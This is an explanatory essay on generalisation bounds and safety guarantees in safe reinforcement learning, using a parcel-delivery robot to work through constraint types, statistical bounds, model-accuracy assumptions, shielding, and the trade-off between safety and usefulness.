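# Generalisation bounds for safe reinforcement learning, and how to judge safety methods without them

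## Policies, safety constraints and generalisation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward and changing its behaviour to increase that reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also keep some measure of harm below a limit. Researchers work on robots, self-driving cars, medical dosing and other uses where a mistake can injure someone, and many of their methods come with a claim about safety. Judging such a claim requires knowing exactly what counts as safe and how far evidence from training and testing carries over to new situations. A *generalisation bound* addresses the second question. It is a limit on how badly a learned program can do in new cases, and it can be computed from a finite sample of cases and holds with a stated confidence.

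The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*. Take the example of a robot that carries parcels through an office building and must not hit people. At each time step, the process is in some state, which here includes the robot's position and speed, where the people are, and which door the parcel is for. The robot then takes an action, such as steering or braking. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, since people move unpredictably and the same braking can have different results. A reward function assigns a number to each step, say 1 for a completed delivery and a small deduction for delay. Another distribution gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

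A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action from what the robot observes. An *episode*, or rollout, is one run of the policy from start to end, which here is one delivery lasting 1,000 time steps. The *return* is the episode's total reward and measures how well the robot did its job. Many algorithms discount it, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later steps count less. The *cost* is a separate number that records unsafe events. Here it is 1 in each step in which the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise.

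Instead of defining a separate cost, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each contact. If the penalty is too small, a robot that pushes through crowds earns the highest return, and if it is too large, a robot that never leaves the depot does. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that finding the right penalty takes slow manual tuning for each problem. A constraint on the cost avoids this tuning.

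### What counts as safe

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing such a constraint. Most of the well-known algorithms use a limit on *expected total cost*. Averaged over episodes, the total cost must not exceed a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a constraint. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

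A *chance constraint* limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during the episode, so a delivery with one contact counts the same as a delivery with forty. The strictest form, *no failure ever*, requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1.

Suppose the building's owner is choosing between a budget of 0.5 contact steps per delivery and a 1% limit on the chance of any contact. Three invented policies show how these constraints differ.

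| What the policy does | Expected total cost | Chance of any contact | Budget of 0.5 | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches someone for one step in every second delivery | 0.5 | 50% | met | broken |
| Pushes through a crowd in 1 delivery of 100, with 50 steps of contact | 0.5 | 1% | met | met |
| Pins someone to a wall for 400 steps in 1 delivery of 500 | 0.8 | 0.2% | broken | met |

The policy that touches someone in every second delivery stays within the expected-cost budget, even though its failure rate is fifty times what the chance constraint permits. With a budget of 1, it could touch someone in every delivery, and this is Chen and colleagues' main objection to expected-cost constraints in safety-critical work. Discounting makes the problem worse because later contacts count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a contact at step 300 adds only about 0.049 to the discounted cost,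 so a robot that touches someone at that step in every delivery still meets a budget of 0.05.

An average also doesn't show how much episodes differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which one action brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and another ends the episode. If damage must stay within 5 units with probability 1, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then ends the episode. If the cap applies only to *expected* damage, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. With this policy, about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and roughly one in forty reaches 20.

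As Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, expected-cost and chance constraints are not equivalent. However, a tight enough expected-cost budget does imply a chance constraint. The probability that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for each step, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. So an undiscounted budget of 0.01 contact steps enforces the 1% limit. In Chen and colleagues' version, which uses the share of time spent safely, this means a robot with 1,000-step episodes must be free of contact for 99.999% of steps on average. Such a budget also rules out acceptable policies, including the one that pushes through a crowd once in a hundred deliveries. Chen and colleagues show that, if the policies are flexible enough to represent any behaviour, the resulting loss of return is at most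 about the tolerated failure probability times the rate at which return would rise if the constraint were loosened.

For some uses even a small failure probability is too much. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of planetary exploration, where one violation may be catastrophic, and require the constraint to hold at every step, during training as well as afterwards. They call the problem intractable without further assumptions. Theirs include a margin of safety in the best policy, an emergency stop that returns the agent to a safe starting state, and a reliable measure of how uncertain the predicted costs are. What they then prove is safety with high probability, which is weaker than the constraint they started from. (A delivery robot's emergency stop would only partly qualify, since a person can walk into a stationary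 robot.)

Imposing a constraint of any form does not show that the trained policy meets it. Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms lists no theoretical safety guarantee for several of the best-known methods, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains a policy to keep its expected cost within a budget. Evidence that policies from these methods meet their constraints has to come from data.

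### From a sample to a bound

Take one finished policy and run it for $n$ independent deliveries, scoring each delivery 1 if the robot touched anyone and 0 if it did not. The average score $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate. The true failure rate $p$ is the average over all deliveries that the building could produce, and nobody can observe it. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far $p$ can lie above $\hat p$. In the form that Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives, for independent scores between 0 and $C$,

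$$\Pr(p>\hat p+s)\le e^{-2ns^2/C^2}.$$

The derivation takes the exponential of the error, applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative random quantity seldom exceeds its mean many times over), and picks the free parameter that makes the result smallest. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p\le\hat p+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

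If the robot touched someone in 10 of 1,000 deliveries and $\delta$ is 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the failure rate is at most 4.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many deliveries, and a margin of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.5 million. (Exact methods that work from the count of failures do better when failures are few.)

A large $C$ can make the margin too wide to be useful. To bound the expected number of contact steps, testers must allow for up to 1,000 per delivery, so the same 1,000 deliveries leave a margin of about 39 contact steps, against a budget of 0.5. Chance constraints are convenient for testing because each episode is scored 0 or 1, but they are awkward to train on because standard algorithms need a gradient that Chen and colleagues describe as not readily available.

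Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy that someone fixed before seeing the test data, but not to one picked because of those data. If 100 policies each have a true failure rate of 5% and each is tested on 50 deliveries, any one of them has a 7.7% chance of a clean record, so about eight will have one. An owner who picks one of those eight will see a perfect test record, but the robot will still hit somebody in about one delivery in twenty.

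The *union bound* repairs this for a finite set of $M$ policies. The chance that at least one of $M$ bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so it is enough to allow each bound an error probability of $\delta/M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $i$ in the set then satisfies

$$p_i\le\hat p_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and the owner may pick whichever policy looks best. With 1,000 deliveries per policy, the margin grows from 3.9 points for one policy to 6.2 for a hundred and 9.2 for a million. Alquier describes the logarithm of $M$ as the price of learning which candidate is best. It is a modest price until the candidates are all the settings of a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the formula then limits the failure probability to about 105. Such a bound is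 *vacuous*: true, but empty, because no probability exceeds 1. PAC-Bayes bounds, the subject of Alquier's tutorial, replace the count of policies with a measure of how far training moved from a starting distribution.

### What the confidence level means

The *confidence level*, $1-\delta$, is the probability, over the random draw of test data, that the procedure yields a true bound. A laboratory that certifies 200 fixed policies at 95% confidence, each on fresh data, should expect at most about ten wrong bounds and will not know which ones they are.

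In the statement "at most 4.9% of deliveries fail, with 95% confidence", the 95% describes how often the test procedure would give a true bound if it were repeated. It does not mean that 95% of deliveries are safe, or that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being true. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the second mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows after. Giving this particular bound a probability would require assuming a prior distribution over failure rates, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. The same guide adds that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. This matters a great deal for learned policies, because the 95% does not cover the chance that the test deliveries were unlike the real ones.

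Experts misread these statements too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 562 Dutch students and researchers in which only about 2% recognised all six false readings of a 95% confidence interval. Performance was almost unrelated to experience. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but later surveys found similar difficulties.

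In Chen and colleagues' paper, a "$(1-\delta)$-safe" policy stays safe throughout an episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the tolerated failure rate, though it is easy to mistake for a confidence parameter.

### Three gaps between evidence and use

Hoeffding's inequality needs scores that are *i.i.d.*, meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. What the testers draw, and from where, decides which of three gaps the result can bridge. The division follows Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who describe each environment by a "context", such as a level number or a floor plan, that stays fixed during an episode. (They shorten "contextual Markov decision process" to CMDP, the usual abbreviation for the constrained kind.)

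The *episode gap* is the difference between the test episodes and new episodes in the same, known environment. The robot works in the building where the testers tried it, and only the starting positions and people's movements vary. A thousand independent deliveries in that building are a sample of 1,000, and the 4.9% bound applies unchanged.

The *environment gap* lies between the tested environments and new environments from the same distribution. Here the maker has tested the robot in a random sample of office buildings and sells it to office buildings in general. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) work in this setting in *PAC-Bayes Control*. They assume that the training environments are i.i.d. draws from some distribution, which they don't need to describe. The sample size is now the number of buildings, because deliveries in the same building share its blind corners and narrow doors. Fifty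 deliveries in each of 20 buildings still make 1,000, but the margin at 95% confidence rises from 3.9 points to 27.

The *shift gap* is the gap between the tested environments and environments from a different distribution, as when a hospital buys a robot that its maker tested in offices. Testing in more offices does not narrow this gap, and an agent with a perfect record in training can fail dangerously in the new environment. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove performance guarantees for new environments without further assumptions about how they relate to the old ones, because one can always construct a new environment in which the learned behaviour is wrong.

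The environment gap is easy to tell from the shift gap when the experimenter controls the distribution. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some tests hold back a few target speeds from the range used in training, while others change the structure of the task. In other studies the two gaps can be hard to separate. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained insulin-and-meal advice policies on one simulated diabetes patient per group and tested them on nine others. With CPO, time in the healthy blood glucose range fell from 87.3% on the training patient to 76.7% on the unseen ones, below the 80% they give as a safety requirement. They call this distribution shift, but it fits the environment gap just as well, with a training sample of one patient. For a sample of that size, Hoeffding's margin at 95%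 confidence is 122 percentage points.

Kirk and colleagues call the size of a drop like this the *generalisation gap*, which is average performance in the training environments minus average performance in the test environments. They warn against using it alone, because a policy that acts at random performs badly in both and so has a gap near zero. Kwon and colleagues' results include a similar case. One of their eight algorithms, a projection-based variant of CPO, did slightly better on unseen patients than on the training patient, but kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time on both.

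## Finding what a safety guarantee assumes about its model

Hoeffding's inequality requires test episodes but no knowledge of how the building works. The designers of many safe reinforcement learning methods instead start from a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. They use the model to prove that the policy will stay safe, sometimes from the first episode of training. Such a proof could replace a great deal of testing, but it applies to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate. Nobody can tell how strong the safety guarantee is without an *accuracy guarantee*, which is a proved limit on how wrong the model can be in the situations where the policy will use it.

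Guarantees with similar wording can also differ greatly in meaning. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that its algorithm is safe in all episodes with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) proves that its agent avoids unsafe states with probability at least $1-p$. If $\delta$ and $p are both 0.05, either result could be described as "safe with 95% probability". In the ActSafe theorem, "safe" means that the *expected* total cost stays within a budget, which can still allow frequent contact with hazards, and the 95% is the chance, over the random course of learning, that this holds in every episode. In the shielding theorem, the 95% is the chance that a run never reaches an unsafe state.

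So a reader has to establish which quantity the theorem bounds, over which population of cases, at what confidence and under which assumptions. Both theorems concern a single environment with fixed dynamics, so they address only the episode gap. If an assumption fails, usually no guarantee remains, because the proof contains no weaker bound.

### How small model errors add up

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states lies within distance $e$ of the true one. Now imagine running the model and the real building side by side, from the same start and with the same policy, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. While the two runs still agree, each further step separates them with probability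 at most $e$. By the union bound, the chance that they separate within $H$ steps is at most $He$. Until they separate, whatever happens in one also happens in the other, so for any event $A$, such as a contact with a person,

$$|P_{\text{real}}(A)-P_{\text{model}}(A)|\le He.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $H=1{,}000$ the limit is 1, which is uninformative. A slightly sharper version, $1-(1-e)^H$, gives 0.63, and errors of that size can occur. For example, a model might be perfect except that it leaves out a 0.1% chance per step that somebody walks out of a doorway into the robot. The predicted contact rate would then be zero, while the real rate over 1,000 steps would be 63%. To turn a predicted failure rate of 0.5% into a guarantee of at most 1% over 1,000 steps, the designers would need $e$ to be at most 0.000005.

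Expected total cost is even more sensitive. The predicted chance of contact at step $t$ can be off by $te$, and these errors add up to about $H^2e/2$ over the episode. In the example, that is 500 contact steps, against a budget of 0.5.

### Why accuracy on past data is not enough

Engineers usually measure a model's average error on recorded data. That average can be a poor guide to the new policy, because training tends to change which situations the robot visits and how often. An optimiser searches for actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, and an action's predicted cost can be low because the action is safe or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose the recorded deliveries never used the loading ramp, and the model, which has no data on the ramp, predicts that it is empty. The optimised policy may then send the robot down the ramp every time, while the average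 error on the records stays as low as before. This is much the same selection effect as choosing one robot out of a hundred for its clean test record.

*Coverage* is the extent to which the data represent the situations that a policy will meet. One measure divides the share of the policy's time spent in each state and action by the share of the data collected there, and takes the largest ratio, $C$. The model's average error under the new policy is at most $C$ times its average error on the data, $\bar e$, so event probabilities over $H$ steps are off by at most $HC\bar e$. If the ramp makes up 0.1% of the data and 10% of the new policy's time, $C$ is at least 100, and an average error of 0.00001 again gives a limit of at least 1. If the data contain no ramp, $C$ is infinite. $C$ depends on how the policy behaves in the real building, so nobody can calculate it exactly before running the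 policy there.

### Shielding with a known model

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that the model predicts may lead to failure. To build their shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues first compute, before training, each state's probability of ever leading to an unsafe state under the safest possible policy. The usual algorithm can underestimate this probability if it stops early, so they use a variant that gives an upper bound, $\beta(s)$.

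The agent then starts with a risk allowance $p$, say 1%. With every action, it chooses an allowance for each state that might come next. The average of these new allowances, weighted by the model's transition probabilities, must not exceed the current allowance, and each state must receive at least its $\beta$. Any policy that obeys these rules reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$, however well trained it is, so the guarantee also holds during training.

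Suppose a robot with a 1% risk allowance reaches a junction. In the model, going straight on leads to an empty hall with probability 0.9 and to a crowded hall with probability 0.1. In the crowded hall, even the most careful policy touches someone 5% of the time. That uses half of the allowance (0.1 × 5% = 0.5%), and the other half permits a risk of about 0.56% in the empty hall (0.5% / 0.9), so the shield lets the robot go. If the hall is really crowded 30% of the time, the same choice can carry a risk of 1.9%.

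The accuracy assumption here is that the designers know every transition probability that matters for safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this a strong assumption and point out that most shielding methods share it. They could satisfy it in their tests because they knew the rules of the test worlds. In one, a grid of 400 squares with a bridge over lava, the agent slips in an unintended direction 4% of the time, and the shield's model includes that probability. The six test worlds ranged from 81 states to about 100,000, with permitted failure probabilities between 0.1% and 5%. In all of them, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training. This is good evidence that the method works when the probabilities are right, but it doesn't show how a robot maker would get them for a real building.

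Some methods check a trained network instead of restricting it, and they can rest on the same assumption. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker divide the possible states into boxes and compute an upper limit on the probability that a trained network fails within $k$ steps from anywhere in a box. The boxes let them cover infinitely many starting states. They assume a known model of the physics and of the probabilities of faulty actions.

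### Safe exploration with an uncertain model

When nobody knows the dynamics, the agent has to learn them while staying safe. As and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near past data and large elsewhere, so a planner can use it to address the coverage problem directly by avoiding situations that the data do not represent.

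ActSafe starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. Their safety has to be established separately, and ActSafe suggests using a simulator or recorded demonstrations. After each episode, the algorithm puts an error band around the Gaussian process's predictions and treats any dynamics inside the band as possible. A policy counts as safe only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst dynamics in the band. Among the policies that pass, the algorithm runs one that visits situations where the model is least certain. The new data narrow the band, more policies pass, and after enough exploration the algorithm turns to maximising reward. This may take many episodes. The number that the theorem proves sufficient grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

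The proof works if the true dynamics lie inside the band for every state and action, after every episode. As and colleagues derive this from assumptions about the noise and the assumption that the *norm* of the dynamics is at most a number $B$. The norm roughly measures how large and jagged a function is, relative to a chosen formula for how similar two situations are. Somebody has to supply $B$, and too small a value makes the band too narrow. Data can never confirm that $B is large enough, because a function may vary in any way between the recorded points, though data can reveal that $B$ is too small. Bayesian bounds on harm need a similar assumption, that the true theory is in the set under consideration, and proposals for guaranteed safe AI also depend on an adequate model of the world.

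Finding the worst dynamics in the band is generally intractable, so practical versions use approximations that the proof does not cover. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, close this gap by drawing $M$ complete models at random from the Gaussian process. A policy must keep its expected cost below the budget, less a margin, in every one of them. If $M$ is large enough, at least one drawn model probably lies within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe in that model is nearly safe in reality, and the margin makes up the difference:

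$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost in one step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random noise. The ratio $\zeta/\sigma_w$ has the role that $e$ had earlier, and the error in expected cost again grows with the square of the episode length. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm runs then has an expected cost within the budget. One $\delta$ accounts for the drawn models and the other for the error band. Vignola and colleagues state that this guarantee does not limit the cost of each individual episode.

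The required accuracy is very high. For example, a problem might have four state variables, noise of 0.01, and episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step. If the initial policy is known to stay 0.5 below the budget, the margin must be smaller than 0.5, so $\zeta$ must be below 2.5 billionths. The number of models required also grows exponentially with $d_x$ and with $B^2$. For $B=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 200 million models, without accounting for how small $\zeta$ must be. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer models gave safe policies in their experiments, but their theorem does not apply to a run that uses fewer than the formula requires.

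The experiments do show that allowing for model error matters for safety. As and colleagues let ActSafe explore simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks for ten episodes each, and it incurred no safety cost. A variant that planned with only the mean prediction was unsafe. Vignola and colleagues found the same contrast on two such tasks, each with five random seeds.

For harder problems, both groups use methods that their theorems don't cover. The camera-based version of ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It also begins with 200,000 steps of data collection with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, so it aims for safety during learning only after that. Vignola and colleagues fitted a similar group of networks to recorded drives, then used it to control a remote-controlled race car 60 times a second. Over three seeds,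 the car kept its collision cost within the limit, while a version that relied on the mean estimate had higher costs. These results are encouraging, but disagreement between networks has no proved relation to their error, and networks that learned from the same data can all make the same mistake.

### What defenders can say

Some assumption is unavoidable. As and colleagues call safe exploration without assumptions ill-posed, and they are right, because in a completely unknown environment the first action could be fatal. Stating assumptions also gives critics something definite to dispute, which a table of benchmark scores does not. The assumptions are often conservative too. ActSafe plans for the worst dynamics in its band, though the true dynamics are probably milder, so it lost some reward in the experiments.

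Engineers can also check part of what they assume by holding back some data and counting how often the true next state falls inside the predicted band. If a band meant to contain it 99% of the time does so only 90% of the time, they can widen the band. But held-back data usually come from the same parts of the state space as the training data, so a good result doesn't show that the band is reliable in states the training data don't cover.

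Caution in one part of a proof also does not make up for a false assumption in another. If a theorem limits the failure probability to $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the overall chance of failure is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$ plus the probability that some assumption is false. If we estimate that last probability at 10%, cutting $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 0.01% lowers this bound only slightly.

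### A checklist applied to one theorem

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a shield with a Gaussian process. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and an *invariant set*, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controls it. When the learned policy proposes an action, the Gaussian process predicts the states that would follow if the system took that action and then ran the backup controller for a number of steps (20 by default). The shield surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability $1-\varepsilon_t$. The system takes the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup acts.

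| Question | Answer for this theorem |
|---|---|
| Which quantity does it limit? | The probability of leaving the safe region at any point in an episode; the limit $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the per-step risks $\varepsilon_t$ |
| Over which population? | Random disturbances and sensor noise in one system with fixed dynamics, from starting states inside the invariant set |
| At what confidence? | $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the Gaussian process's error bands are wrong; the published bounds leave $\delta$ out |
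| Under which assumptions? | The invariant set is correct, the dynamics are smooth, the error bands are right and the predicted states are close to Gaussian |
| What if one of them fails? | No bound remains |

Readers can check the published bounds by multiplying the per-step risk by the number of steps and subtracting the result from 1. The caption of the paper's results table gives a per-step risk of 0.00001, which would mean a safety probability of at least 0.998 over the 200 steps of the cart-pole task. The table lists 0.98, which fits a risk of 0.0001, the default in the paper's list of settings. The bounds of 0.90 for the two 1,000-step tasks also fit 0.0001.

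The ellipsoids have a subtler problem. Goodall and Belardinelli set their radius, 3.82 standard deviations by default, from the normal distribution in one dimension. Cart-pole has four state variables, and in four dimensions an ellipsoid of that radius holds about 99.4% of a Gaussian's probability, well short of the intended 99.99%. (The effect on safety is smaller than this suggests, because each safety limit in cart-pole, such as the maximum angle of the pole, concerns one variable at a time.)

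Goodall and Belardinelli also tested whether the predicted states are close to Gaussian, using 5,000 samples for each time step. In one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of the 21 time steps failed. They consider the departures mostly negligible, and a test with that many samples does detect harmless departures. More important, the samples came from the Gaussian process itself, so the tests check an approximation inside the model, not whether the model matches the system. The training runs are better evidence on that point. Safety violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated. By the end, the measured safety probability was 1.000 in all ten tasks, averaged over five seeds.

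For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall and Belardinelli checked even the invariant set by sampling, using 256 simulated runs for each candidate set. If all 256 runs stay inside, the exit rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence, and the theorem requires it to be zero. The set that passed was also so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The backup controller therefore produced both Hopper's perfect safety record and its return of 1,000, which is exactly the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

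## Checking that a safe method is also useful

A delivery robot that never leaves its depot could match Hopper's perfect safety record. As long as nobody walks into it, its expected cost is zero and it meets a chance constraint at any level. A robot that hands every delivery to a human porter is exactly as safe as the porter. Both policies can satisfy a safety theorem, but neither makes the robot useful.

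A safety guarantee needs a *usefulness guarantee* too, meaning a proved lower limit on how well the safe policy does its job, or a proved upper limit on how often it refuses to act or asks for help. Both guarantees must hold for the same policy at the same settings. Most safe methods have a threshold that trades reward for caution, so proving safety at one threshold and getting good returns at another doesn't show that any single policy is both safe and useful.

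### Learning with the answer "I don't know"

Rivest and Sloan (1988) addressed this problem in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. They studied algorithms that learn a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples and then output a program to classify new cases. The program may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call an algorithm *reliable* if its programs never give a wrong "yes" or "no". They point out that an algorithm can be reliable without looking at any examples, by always producing a program that answers "I don't know" to every case. So they also require the algorithm to be useful, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, its program answers "I don't know" in less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases.

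The method keeps every possible rule that fits all the examples so far, and the program answers only when all of these rules give the same answer. The correct rule is always among them, so that answer is right. One example is learning who counts as a dependant for income tax. The program is allowed to answer "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, because such cases are very rare.

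Reliability holds for every possible case, but the limit on how often the program answers "I don't know" holds only for the distribution that supplied the examples. If the distribution shifts, the program may answer "I don't know" too often to be useful, but any other answer it gives will still be correct. A safe method should fail this way, though the guarantee of correctness depends on the correct rule being among the candidates from the start.

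A fixed distribution is unrealistic for a robot, whose own behaviour changes which situations it meets. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed the KWIK framework for this setting. An adversary may choose every input. The learner must either answer to within $\varepsilon$ of the truth or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it must make no error in the entire run, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit.

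Unanimity also works for a finite set $H$ of candidate rules without noise. Each time the learner says "I don't know", the outcome it then sees rules out at least one candidate, so it says this at most $|H|-1$ times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups of drinkers but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times before it can predict every fight.

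If the true rule is not in $H$, the framework still limits how often the learner can say "I don't know", but its answers may be wrong. This is a safety risk because a learner with the wrong candidate rules can stop asking for help and start making mistakes.

Forbidding all errors can also make a learner answer "I don't know" far more often. Suppose that exactly one of $2^{20}$ situations, about a million, is dangerous. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* shows that a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" in all but one of them. A learner that may make one error never needs to, because it can answer "safe" until it is wrong. In general, allowing $k$ errors limits the number of "I don't know" answers to at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate hypotheses. With a million candidates, allowing two errors reduces the limit from 999,999 to 300.

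Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, calls this trade-off between abstaining and erring fundamental. The trade-off is worthwhile when errors do little harm, but in the example with one dangerous situation, the single permitted error is the accident.

A learner's usefulness also depends on what it finds out when it abstains. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), a learner that abstains takes a fixed penalty and does not see the correct answer. A robot that asks a porter what to do can learn from the reply, as a KWIK learner does. But if a shield blocks the robot's action, the robot never finds out whether the action was safe, so the action may stay blocked forever.

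### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar idea to predictions of harm. They imagine a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others can outvote the correct member. But the committee's highest estimate of harm is certain to be at least as high as the correct member's.

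Their bound makes this precise with Bayesian probabilities. Each theory $i$ starts with a prior weight $P(i)$, and the data $Z_{1:t}$ turn this into a posterior weight. Rank the theories from most to least plausible. A theory belongs to the plausible set $I^\alpha$ if its posterior weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let $i^*$ be the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$ and for every action $x_t$ under consideration,

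$$P(\text{harm}\mid Z_{1:t},i^*,x_t)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid Z_{1:t},i,x_t).$$

The left-hand side is the true probability of harm, which nobody can observe. The right-hand side is the probability of harm under the most cautious plausible theory, and a *guardrail* can reject any action for which this estimate exceeds a chosen threshold.

The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data, which means the data seldom count heavily against it. The reciprocal of its posterior weight does not rise on average, and the chance that this reciprocal ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. That is more than $\alpha$, and combined weights never exceed 1, so the true theory is always in the set. The proof does not require i.i.d. data,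 so the agent's actions may influence what it sees.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. Suppose a robot has four theories about a corridor, with these invented numbers:

| Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm | In the plausible set if $\alpha$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| 4% | 2% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.01 |

With $\alpha=0.1$ the estimate of harm is 0.5%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1% lets the robot enter. With $\alpha=0.03$ the estimate is 2% and the robot stays out. With $\alpha=0.005$ it is 60%, because of a theory that is almost certainly false. (The average over all four theories is 0.9%, which would let the robot in.)

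The theorem requires a very small $\alpha$. If the prior gives the true theory a weight of one in a million, 95% confidence needs $\alpha$ below one in 20 million. A theory with barely more posterior weight than that can then be enough to block an action. Outside constructed problems, nobody knows $P(i^*)$, so nobody can confirm that $\alpha$ is small enough. If the prior leaves out the true theory, there is no guarantee. For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't need $\alpha$, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

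The experiment tested the guardrails on an "exploding bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. This bandit had ten arms, each described by ten binary features. An arm's average reward depended on its features and on ten hidden binary weights shared by all arms, so trying one arm also gave evidence about the others. Harm meant receiving a reward above a set limit, which made the bandit explode and ended the episode. The most rewarding arms were therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and also ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

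Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near 1 rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near 0 it rejected almost every action, so both deaths and reward were low. At values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a simpler guardrail that averages the predictions of all theories. When the threshold permitted a 10% risk per step, even a guardrail that used the true theory had a high death rate, since 25 steps at that risk would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

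The experiment had 1,024 possible lists of weights, all equally likely at the start, so unlike in most cases, the required $\alpha$ is known. It must be below 0.00005 for 95% confidence, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore applies only to very cautious settings. The settings that earned good rewards may still be reasonable choices, but only the count of explosions supports their safety.

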